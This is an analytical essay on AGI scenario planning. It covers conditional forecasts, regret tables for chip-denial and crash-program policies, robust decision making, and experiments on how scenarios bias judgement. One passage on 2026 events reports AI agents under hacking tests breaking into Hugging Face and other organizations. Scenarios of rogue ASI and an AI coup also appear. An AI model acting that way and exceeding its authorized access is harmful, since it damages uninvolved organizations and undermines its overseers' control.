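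The 80 and the 20 are the method's weak point. Officials can check the forecast about the Chinese model against events, but they can't check the judgement about what it implies for a scenario decades away, at least not in time to use it. The method does make that judgement explicit, so two officials who disagree can compare their numbers.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried something similar with Foretell, a pilot project that asked a crowd of forecasters specific, near-term questions connected to broad scenarios about technology and security. The project started from a problem that Tetlock and his colleagues had themselves recognized, which is that questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to interest policymakers.

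### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think that officials often ignore forecasts because a forecast doesn't show what difference a decision would make. If Washington learns that China has a 20 percent chance of drawing level, it still doesn't know whether export controls would lower that chance. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how likely China is to draw level by 2030 if Washington keeps the controls, and how likely if it lifts them.

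The difference between the two answers is easy to misread. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, and lifting the controls has no effect in any of them. In 50, China makes its own good chips and has an 80 percent chance of catching up. In the other 50, its chips are poor and the chance is 20 percent. Washington lifts the controls in 40 of the first group, because they no longer seem worth keeping, but in only 10 of the second.

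China then draws level in 34 of the 50 futures without controls (32 + 2) and in 16 of the 50 with them (8 + 8). An accurate forecaster would put China's chances of drawing level at 68 percent if Washington lifts the controls and 32 percent if it keeps them. An official could easily conclude that the controls halve China's chances, although in this example they have no effect.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by also specifying the state of China's chip industry, or by answering just before the decision, when they know most of what the officials know. Even then, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because Washington will either keep the controls or lift them.

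### RAND's 2026 review

In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as "scenario-structuring tools", not as dates to plan around. They recommend preparing for AGI to arrive soon without first agreeing on how likely that is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. A forecast would help a team decide how its scenarios should differ. For example, if forecasters disagree mainly about whether present methods can reach AGI, the team needs a scenario for each answer.

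This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which scenarios should get planners' limited time. The review recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, which still leaves too many. It rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. A planner could reasonably put numbers on the trends and use only rough words for the dates.

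The review also suggests triggers for reconsidering a plan, which RAND's eight scenarios lack. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Another is AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. Neither passes the clairvoyance test yet, because officials would still have to decide which projects count, how often the AI must succeed, and how to measure the share of research that is automated. They would preferably settle this before a company announces that it has met either condition.

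The review discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text. RAND's researchers supplied the outlines, revised the drafts and checked every reference. They report that the models had invented some papers, misattributed quotations and used terms inconsistently, but they noticed no systematic bias. Using these companies' models to draft the review still seems at odds with its own advice that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

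At least one inconsistency remained after the checks. The review's summary defines "high-level machine intelligence", the event with the 2047 date, as machines outperforming people at every task. Later chapters define it as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. A scenario team using the 2047 date should take the definition from the survey.

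## Comparing policies across scenarios

Even if officials don't agree on how likely each scenario is, they can compare policies by asking how each would do in every scenario. One policy may do acceptably well in all of them. If none does, officials still learn in which scenarios a favored policy would fail.

### Stress-testing a policy

Analysts call this stress-testing or wind-tunnelling. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes the usual form as a workshop in which participants discuss how a policy might perform in several futures and how they could change it. Officials also do this without using either term. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports that American officials challenged each other with "what if" scenarios during the Cuban missile crisis to find the weak points in each plan.

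A US policy of denying China advanced chips does well in "The New '90s", where effective export controls are one possible reason for the American lead. In "Cold War 2", China catches up despite the controls, which at best delay it. In "The Wild Frontier", powerful models spread and other producers soon make the chips, so the controls protect very little. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the controls help make Beijing desperate.

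The last two failures need different fixes. No change to the controls would make them work in "The Wild Frontier", so Washington would need a second policy, such as stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", it might help if Washington let Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power for civilian work and decided in advance which controls it would lift in a standoff over Taiwan. The team then has to test the amended policy in all four scenarios again, because the rented computing power that calms Beijing in one may help China catch up in another.

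Finally, the team names a signpost for each failure. For "The Wild Frontier", it might be a chipmaker outside the controls starting to sell advanced chips in volume. For "Mushroom Cloud Computing", it might be Chinese leaders starting to call the controls a threat to the country's survival. An official who notices that change early can offer the concession before a standoff begins.

A team can also stress-test the text of a policy without holding a workshop. *Stress-testing university AI governance* looks for the point at which universities' published rules would stop working if AI became more capable within one familiar activity. In the scenario, the AI first assists a person, then does work the person delegates, and finally replaces the person. A government could test its export regulations the same way, for example by asking whether they still apply once a Chinese company rents chips abroad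 instead of buying them. This method finds gaps in the wording but can't show whether anyone would enforce the rules.

### Scoring three policies

The scores below are invented to make several policies easier to compare. They reflect an American point of view, with 0 for a disaster and 100 for the best result Washington could hope for. Chip denial is the policy just described. The crash program is a national effort to build AGI before anyone else, putting that goal above almost all others. Verification and crisis channels means developing ways to check what rivals do in their data centers and keeping lines to Beijing open for emergencies. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far a policy's score falls below the best score of any listed policy in that scenario.

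| Policy | Cold War 2 | The New '90s | The Wild Frontier | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | 60 (0) | 80 (20) | 20 (20) | 10 (30) | 30 |
| Crash program | 50 (10) | 100 (0) | 10 (30) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Verification and crisis channels | 55 (5) | 75 (25) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 25 |

In "The New '90s", for example, the crash program scores 100 and chip denial scores 80, so chip denial has a regret of 20. A cautious official might choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is verification, at 25.

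Removing "The Wild Frontier" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" changes the largest regrets to 20 for chip denial, 10 for the crash program and 25 for verification. The crash program now ranks first and verification last, although the policies and their scores haven't changed. A team that favored a crash program could get this result by leaving out the futures in which it fails, and an honest team could leave them out by accident. For instance, RAND's eight scenarios include no American attack on a Chinese AI project, so a policy that made such an attack more likely would not score worse for it in a table built from those scenarios.

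The result also depends on which policies the team lists. Suppose someone adds a drive to put AI into every American factory and military unit, and it scores 90, 70, 20 and 0. Its largest regret is 40, so nobody minimizing the largest regret would choose it. But it raises the best score in "Cold War 2" from 60 to 90, which gives verification a regret of 35 there and chip denial a regret of 30. Chip denial's largest regret is now the smallest of the four policies'. Yet adding a poor alternative gives an official who prefers verification to chip denial no obvious reason to change her mind. She could avoid the problem by comparing the policies' worst scores instead, because adding a policy doesn't change the others' scores. Verification still wins by that rule with all four scenarios. But this rule also depends on which scenarios the team includes, since with only "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s",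 the new policy's worst score is 70 and it wins.

Small errors in the scores can also change which policy wins. If verification scored 34 in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" instead of 40, chip denial's largest regret would fall to 24, less than verification's 25. Nobody can estimate the effect of a crisis channel to within six points. The table is more reliable for finding ways to improve a policy. Chip denial does worst in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". An amendment that raised its score there from 10 to 30 without hurting it elsewhere would cut its largest regret to 20, also less than verification's.

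The scores for a real comparison could come from experts or from generative AI. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about legal and policy measures in a Delphi study, which collects judgements in rounds and usually lets the experts revise them after seeing the group's answers. For a table like this one, experts would have to score each policy separately in each scenario, because a single overall score hides how likely each expert thinks each scenario is. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite scenarios as if a policy were in force and to evaluate the results. This method can score far more cases than a panel could read, but the scores reflect what the model has learned about how such stories go.

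### How much probability the choice needs

The official may not need a probability for every scenario. Suppose she gives "The New '90s" a probability *p* and divides the rest equally among the other three. The crash program beats verification by 25 points in "The New '90s" and loses to it by 5, 30 and 40 points in the others, an average of 25. It therefore does better on average only if 25*p* is greater than 25(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 50 percent. Under this assumption, chip denial is never the best of the three policies.

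She therefore only has to decide whether "The New '90s" is more likely than the other three scenarios together. If she thinks its chance is between 10 and 30 percent, she can reject the crash program without settling on an exact figure.

This result depends partly on dividing the remaining probability equally. If all of it went to "Cold War 2", the crash program would overtake verification once "The New '90s" reached about 17 percent, although chip denial would be better than both until 33 percent. If it all went to "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the crash program would overtake verification at about 62 percent. So above 62 percent the crash program is best however she divides the rest, and below 17 percent it never beats verification. Between those figures, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely the other scenarios are.

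This calculation also assumes that Washington's choice of policy doesn't affect the odds of each scenario, which is doubtful because a crash program could convince Beijing that it was about to fall behind for good. Suppose "The New '90s" has a 60 percent chance and the others about 13 percent each. The crash program then averages 68 points and verification 63. If starting the program shifts ten percentage points of probability from "The New '90s" to "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the program's average falls to 58, below verification's 63. An official who takes the odds from a forecaster needs to know which policy the forecaster expected Washington to follow.

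### Robust decision making

Four scenarios and twelve scores leave out nearly all the possible futures between the scenarios. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote that any small number of stories about the long-term future "is bound to be wrong". In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test policies in hundreds to millions of futures and look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that the aim is better decisions, not better predictions.

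The analysts first sort what they know under four letters:

- X stands for the uncertainties that the decision-makers can't control, such as how many chips it takes to train AGI.
- L stands for the policy levers, the actions they could take soon.
- R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results.
- M stands for the measures by which the people concerned would rank the results.

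Analysts then write the relationships into a program that calculates what happens for any combination of uncertainties (X) and policies (L). Ten values for each of five uncertainties give 100,000 futures, and testing three policies in each takes 300,000 runs. The computer identifies the futures in which each policy does badly, people suggest a better policy, and the computer searches for futures in which that one fails too.

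Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, using a modified version of a simulation called Wonderland. They began with fixed policies, ranging from staying on the present course to a crash effort, and found none that was robust. They then tried policies that set an environmental target and adjusted the effort to reach it. They settled on Safety Valve, which sets ten-year targets and changes its measures every year to meet them, but eases off when the cost gets too high. It did well in a wide range of futures by four different standards for a good future.

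The researchers then asked colleagues, standing in for the interested parties, to invent surprises that broke with current trends. They added these surprises to the program and tested the policy again. Safety Valve still did badly in some futures. The researchers described these futures as a wager, to show decision-makers what they would be betting on if they adopted the policy. They made no recommendation about the environment because the model lacked the necessary detail and the real interested parties had not taken part.

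The three policies in the table are all fixed, like those the researchers rejected. An adaptive policy might keep the chip controls while Chinese models stay at least six months behind, and trade them for inspections if the gap closes. It could do well in both "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s", provided Washington can measure the gap and Beijing still wants that deal when it closes.

### What written scenarios cannot do

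A team with written scenarios can find one future in which a policy fails, but not under what other conditions it would fail. If a crash program provokes Beijing in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the team can't tell whether it would do so with an American lead of three months or only with one of two years. A computer can test every lead in between. It is also impartial between policies. Lempert and colleagues observe that people are good at ignoring inconvenient facts and persuading themselves of false arguments, while a computer will search for counterexamples to any claim they give it.

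The share of runs in which a policy succeeds is not its probability of success, because the runs are not weighted by how likely they are. If analysts let the American lead range from zero to five years, most runs will have a long lead, even if a long lead is unlikely.

AGI studies mostly lack formulas that relate policies and uncertainties to outcomes. Pavel and colleagues list many uncertainties and describe in words how they might interact, but they propose no policies in enough detail to test, and their four outcomes don't show how much better one future is than another. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters are nearly all uncertainties. The Canadian report adds a list of recommendations. None of the three has a formula for how many months China would lose without foreign chips, how a lead of a few months turns into military power, or when Beijing would use force.

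Nobody knows the right formulas, but the method doesn't require them. According to *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), Bankes, one of the method's inventors, distinguished two kinds of modeling. Analysts can put established knowledge into a single model meant to stand in for the real system, or they can accept that many models are plausible and explore how the conclusions change from one to the next. A team could run one version in which Beijing thinks a close second place is good enough and another in which it doesn't. The team would have to write down both versions exactly, which writers of vignettes don't have to do. Some of the parts already exist, such as RAND's computer model of rival blocs and the payoffs in Root's games.

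Written scenarios can cover possibilities that a computer model misses, because a model explores only what its writers include. A model that treated AI as equipment, for example, would never produce "The AGI Coup." Lempert and colleagues consider stories unmatched at helping people imagine a future unlike the present, and a team could use them to choose a model's uncertainties and invent its surprises. A government without a model can still stress-test its policies in a few scenarios, but it shouldn't call a policy robust just because it passed those tests.

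### Attempts to apply the method to AI

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a small team build an open model of AI governance that think tanks could adapt. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures, and an algorithm would identify the clusters in which a policy fails. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, though RAND's model of rival blocs comes close. *Rebooting AI Governance*, another LessWrong post, also argues for applying similar methods to AI.

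The LessWrong proposal acknowledges two difficulties that also apply to governments. If several organizations base their plans on one model, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, whereas separate plans would probably fail in different ways. Adaptive policies also need signposts that appear early enough to act on. When AI companies and states keep their progress secret, a signpost may appear only when the government already has to act, so the government must make expensive preparations in advance for many futures that never come.

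Lempert has also worked on AI policy, but with a different method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held in Washington in June 2024. Twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, considered two desirable futures set in 2045 and worked backward to the steps that could lead there. They also studied how societies had coped with earlier technologies and monopolies. The exercise used normative scenarios and no computed cases. Participants discussed flexible regulation and international cooperation, but the exercise couldn't show whether either would still work if the future turned out badly.

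### What RAND and the Canadian workshop recommend

Pavel and colleagues say they offer no specific recommendations, but they end with three "implications" for policymakers. Their scenarios support some of these better than others.

The first recommendation is to invest in American leadership in AI. Leadership helps in the two scenarios in which the United States gains power, partly because those scenarios assume it. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", however, a growing American lead alarms Beijing, and in "The AGI Coup" the rush to stay ahead weakens the safeguards. The discussion of "Mushroom Cloud Computing" says that policy will have to balance competition with stability, but the conclusion recommends the investment without that condition, which a stress test would have restored.

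The second is to build strong alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, which Pavel and colleagues call crucial to the scenarios that protect American interests. Only one of the two favorable scenarios fits this. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States needs its allies to keep chips from its rivals. In "The New '90s", the United States depends far less on other countries. Alliances might still be worth having in that scenario, but the scenarios don't show that they are crucial.

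The third policy, stronger methods for keeping AGI safe, has the best support. Unsafe AI causes harm in "The Wild Frontier", "The Corked Bottle" and "The AGI Coup", while both favorable scenarios assume that developers avoid it. Pavel and colleagues say only that such methods "may be necessary", and eight hypothetical scenarios can't support a much stronger claim. Good methods wouldn't be enough in "The Wild Frontier", where the most reckless developers ignore them.

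They also list export controls, research funding and international rules as ways to make AGI development more or less centralized, but never say which the US government should prefer. Their grid can't show which is better, because both rows contain good and bad outcomes.

*AI National Security Scenarios* pairs each scenario with a response:

| Scenario | Response |
|---|---|
| AI Stall | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
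| Precarious Precipice | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Cooperate internationally to prevent uncontrollable ASI |

This gives officials a remedy for each danger, but they have to choose before they know which scenario they are in. A stress test would also cover each response's effects in the other four scenarios. Strengthening cyber defenses would pass easily because it helps in most scenarios and does little harm in any. Promoting adoption is riskier because the more a country depends on AI, the harder the AI will be to switch off if people lose control of it. The report partly addresses this by recommending research to make AI more reliable and limits on its use in areas such as nuclear launch.

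The boldest recommendation is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. This directly addresses the loss of control in "Rogue ASI". In "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower", people can control ASI and the report projects exponential growth, so a delay would postpone substantial benefits. The recommendation still makes sense if losing control of ASI would be far worse than waiting for those benefits. Many people would accept that, but the judgement depends on values and probabilities that the scenarios don't provide.

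It is also more of a result than a policy, because Canada can't prevent American and Chinese companies from building ASI. According to the report, that would take cooperation among all the governments with authority over the leading developers. Canada can draft agreements, fund research on verification and find partners. This more modest advice does better across the scenarios. Canada loses little by following it if AI stalls, and saves time if the leading powers decide they want a treaty, but the advice achieves very little if they never do.

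The report also proposes that rival powers consider rules for "scaled and predictable" sabotage and retaliation, to make sudden escalation less likely. Such rules might prevent a war in "Hypercompetition", but in "Precarious Precipice" preparing to sabotage a rival might itself start a confrontation.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by when to act. They advise governments to keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about the date of AGI, to tighten security as AI becomes more capable, and to help workers when jobs actually change. This works for officials who don't know which scenario they are in, as long as the evidence comes early enough to act on. But a safeguard against losing control of AI would have to be in place before anyone had seen such a loss.

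They also argue that planning for hard scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. This is true of a better defended power grid but not of a crash program, which an official might start out of fear that China will win. In the invented table, a crash program does worst when Beijing feels threatened.

Pavel and colleagues report no government decision that changed because of their scenarios. The Canadian report's stated purpose is to stimulate discussion. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, which shows official interest but not a changed policy. Documenting a change would require a record of what officials planned beforehand, what they decided afterwards and why. Even then, the scenarios might only have supported a decision that officials already favored. Sarma and colleagues say forecasts rarely enter planning unless senior officials insist on it, and the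 same is probably true of scenarios.

### Two signposts in 2026

"The Corked Bottle" depends on an AI accident frightening governments, and on those governments responding with a treaty that limits AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centers. Events in 2026 allow a partial check on both conditions.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. These incidents resemble the scenario's opening because the systems did harm that nobody had asked for. They were less severe than the scenario's example, a large malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, so the first signpost has only partly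 appeared.

The second has not. On 25 September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and Washington also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit (September 2026) described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord puts no limits on either government, and the dialogue is not a treaty. The dates alone don't show that the breaches led to either agreement, and the one with China came out of a summit between the two presidents that also dealt with trade.

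None of this refutes "The Corked Bottle", which doesn't specify how serious the accident must be or how soon the treaty must follow, so a supporter can always wait for a worse accident or a later treaty. An official could fix this with a dated question, such as whether the United States and China will have agreed by the end of 2027 to let foreign inspectors into at least one large data center. If the answer is no, an official who was counting on an accident to lead to a treaty should count on it less.

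These events also show a flaw in the invented table, which treats verification and crisis channels as one policy. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel without agreeing on inspections. An official should score the two separately, because a channel might help in the standoff of "Mushroom Cloud Computing" even if neither government ever lets the other's inspectors in.

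## How scenarios affect their readers

RAND, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the Canadian organizers publish scenarios to change how officials think about AGI. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement, mostly with students but also with professional forecasters and transport planners. They found that scenarios had some useful effects but also led people into some clear errors. No published experiment appears to have tested AI scenarios on policymakers, so the evidence comes from scenarios about other topics, such as oil prices, fisheries and freight.

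### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

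The longer story can't be more probable, because every future that contains both events also contains the break. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. The forecasters also gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance on its own, but a 0.36 percent chance when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students at the University of British Columbia made the same error when they gave a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America a 2.2 percent chance, but gave such a flood caused by an earthquake in California a 3.1 percent chance.

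Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Readers of published scenarios are usually in the same position, because they see an outcome together with its causes and have no version that gives the outcome alone for comparison.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the invasion made the break in relations seem more likely by supplying a cause. People easily believe that relations would end after an invasion, and this belief raises their estimate of the whole story's probability, even if the invasion itself is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that an analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes, although each addition can only make it less probable.

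RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" could mislead readers into judging a threat with a specific motive more likely than a threat made for any reason. Someone who doubts that China will threaten war over Taiwan may find the threat more believable after reading about Beijing's fear of permanent inferiority. That may be reasonable if the reader had overlooked this motive. But the reader should then raise their estimate that China will threaten war for any reason, and that estimate must still be higher than the one for a threat with this motive.

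The arithmetic has a larger effect on longer stories. The table reduces CFG's "Arms Race" to eight steps and assumes, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| An American AI finds unknown flaws in widely used software | 80% |
| The US president starts a secret AI project | 64% |
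| China merges its AI developers into a state consortium | 51% |
| Chinese spies steal American models | 41% |
| China catches up and then falls behind again | 33% |
| American AI comes close to being superhuman | 26% |
| Washington refuses a pause | 21% |
| China invades Taiwan | 17% |

As with the five links of "Cold War 2", each step is likely, but the scenario as a whole will probably not happen. For the scenario to have a 50 percent chance, each of its eight steps would need a probability of about 92 percent.

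The 17 percent is the chance that this whole story happens, not the chance of an invasion. China might invade even if its spies fail or Washington never starts a project. A reader can therefore overrate the story and also underrate the chance of an invasion by forgetting the other ways it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Loss of control over AI may be an outcome of the second kind, since it could happen in many ways that each look far-fetched.

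Some psychologists attribute the fallacy more to the questions than to the people answering them. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that such biases can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Sixty-five percent of the students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did so. The error rate fell to 11 percent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Scenario writers seldom ask their readers such questions.

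### What several scenarios do to confidence

Planners usually write several scenarios so that readers won't put too much faith in one. But in research published in 2005, Tetlock found that working through scenarios led experts to raise their probabilities for many outcomes, even when those outcomes could not all happen.

Suppose an official estimates the probability of each of the five Canadian scenarios, which describe more or less mutually exclusive states of the world in 2030. Before the workshop she gives "AI Stall" 40 percent, "Precarious Precipice" 30, "Hypercompetition" 15, "Hyperpower" 10 and "Rogue ASI" 5. After a day of discussion her figures are 40, 40, 30, 20 and 20, which add up to 150. She can divide them all by 1.5 to get back to 100, but "AI Stall" then falls to 27 percent and "Rogue ASI" ends up at 13. She still can't tell from the corrected figures whether she learned something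 about uncontrolled AI that day or merely pictured it more vividly.

Other researchers have measured confidence directly, with conflicting results. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments in which business students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students put wider ranges around their forecasts after they had used scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy, the same error that misled the forecasters in Istanbul, offsets readers' overconfidence by making an extreme story seem likely enough to take seriously.

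In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, then made fifty-year forecasts of matters such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts. Reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than reading one, although preventing overconfidence is a main reason for writing more than one.

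The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because people can give a wide range and still feel confident in it. An official might widen her estimate of China's lag in AI from six to nine months to a range of zero to eighteen, and feel surer of the new estimate. Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately from confidence, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. The experiments also differed. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice. His students also knew more about their topics than the psychology students did about theirs.

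Seeing opposite scenarios together can also distort how people read each one. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand and the level of a stock index, assuming either a best case or a worst case. Some saw only the scenario they had to assume, while others also saw its opposite. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. Logically, the opposite scenario should have made no difference, since a forecast that assumes the worst case doesn't depend on what would happen in the best case.

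Sets of AGI scenarios contain many such contrasts. RAND's grid puts "The New '90s", in which the United States dominates, next to "Authoritarian Advantage", in which China gains influence. CFG gives most of its scenarios one fairly hopeful ending and one grim one. If the effect applies to these scenarios, readers of either set will exaggerate how good the good futures are and how bad the bad ones are.

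### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

Few researchers have evaluated scenario planning rigorously. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, the literature is full of apparent success stories, which are weak evidence because they don't show the method's limits or how it works. Shell's experience in 1973 is the most famous of these stories. Experiments give better evidence, but most of their participants had little at stake.

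*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are put in different words. An official with this bias might support chip controls if told they have a 60 percent chance of working, but oppose them if told they have a 40 percent chance of failing. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the evidence for this is weaker because the students rated the quality themselves.

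In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a way of managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using software that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

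Advocates of robust decision making, a method Lempert helped to develop, want this attention to the worst case. But a government that reads eight scenarios chosen partly for their tail risks might spend too much on preventing a disaster that will never come. Readers of RAND's vignettes also can't see how each strategy performs across the whole range, as participants in the fishery experiment could.

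Scenarios may also help people give up a strategy that has stopped working. In Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to change their strategy partway through to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy. Officials in a government with a long record of technological leadership may therefore be the hardest to persuade that the next contest will be different. However, the game was designed to reward switching. In real life the old strategy may still be the best one, and a scenario that made officials abandon it would do harm.

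The most realistic tests took place in American transport planning. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three one-day workshops at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency. Each host chose possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, and invited experts from business, government and elsewhere to judge them over a 30-year horizon. A few days before the first two workshops, the experts stated whether the host should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of professions in every group. In the morning each group discussed only its own scenario, and the experts answered the same questions at midday. After lunch everyone heard about all the scenarios, and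 they answered the questions once more at the end.

By the end, the experts at the state department had changed 55 percent of 343 judgements, and those at the port had changed 69 percent of 285. Yet their overall confidence hardly moved, because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. At the port, average confidence was 81.1 percent before the workshop and 81.4 percent after it. This contradicts both earlier findings, that scenarios lower confidence and that they raise it.

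After the morning session, when each had worked with only one scenario, the experts at the port tended to favor investments that suited that scenario. When they changed their judgement of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, the change was favorable 63 percent of the time. For investments that the group had found wasteful, it was unfavorable 69 percent of the time. This result is partly circular, because the same experts' votes decided what counted as useful. Someone who had come to doubt a rail line would both vote against it and rate it lower. Still, the result is a reason to worry that an official who reads only "Cold War 2" before advising on chip controls might favor whatever suits that scenario.

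Experts were less likely to change judgements they had been completely sure of. After seeing one scenario, they changed just over 36 percent of these judgements in each workshop, compared with 56 percent of all judgements at the state department and 71 percent at the port.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how the federal agency should invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to particular projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money and decide later. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent in one day, but it was still the most popular choice. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was too run-down to delay investment.

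None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's considered advice. A day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues might have changed some of the same judgements without any scenarios. The experts also didn't have to answer for their recommendations, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

The studies tested students, business managers and freight experts, and their results may not hold for heads of government. A president deciding whether to start a crash program to build AGI has advisers who disagree, secret intelligence, an election to think about, and a rival who will react. It isn't clear whether scenarios would influence leaders more or less than the people studied. Leaders who are very sure of their views might ignore a scenario, as the most confident experts tended to do. But leaders also have little time to read, and someone who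 remembers one vivid page from a long briefing could be easier to mislead than a student in a laboratory.

### When readers take a scenario for a forecast

The best-known case of readers coming to treat an extreme scenario as the expected future is from climate research. RCP8.5 is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modelers adopted around 2010, and it is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter. It describes a world with a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its developers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction of what will happen if governments do nothing new.

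In January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in a comment in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They thought the policies then in force were more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming than to the nearly 5°C associated with RCP8.5. They objected only to presenting the worst case as the most likely one, not to studying it.

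Mistaking a worst case for a likely one matters because people plan differently for the two. An engineer who wants to know whether a dam would survive the worst case is right to use a high-end emissions pathway. But a study of the expected cost of climate change will be too gloomy if it uses the same pathway without saying how unlikely it is. Someone who hears that the worst case has become implausible may also overcorrect and conclude that the danger has passed, although 3°C of warming would do great harm.

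Readers could mistake AGI scenarios for predictions. A slide or a newspaper article may reproduce one of RAND's vignettes without the report's statement that it is not a prediction. "China could threaten Taiwan if its leaders believed that second place in AGI would be permanent" then becomes "AGI will lead China to threaten Taiwan". Readers have already taken *AI 2027* for a firmer prediction than intended, partly because of its title.

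If writers don't say how likely each scenario is, readers supply their own likelihoods, as the climate dispute of 2001 showed. They will probably give the highest likelihood to the scenario that gets the most attention, which is often the most frightening one.

### Whether publication changes what states do

Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American chip industry built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Gordon Moore called this "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In the same way, optimistic forecasts of AGI can attract the money and talent that speed up its development, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment.

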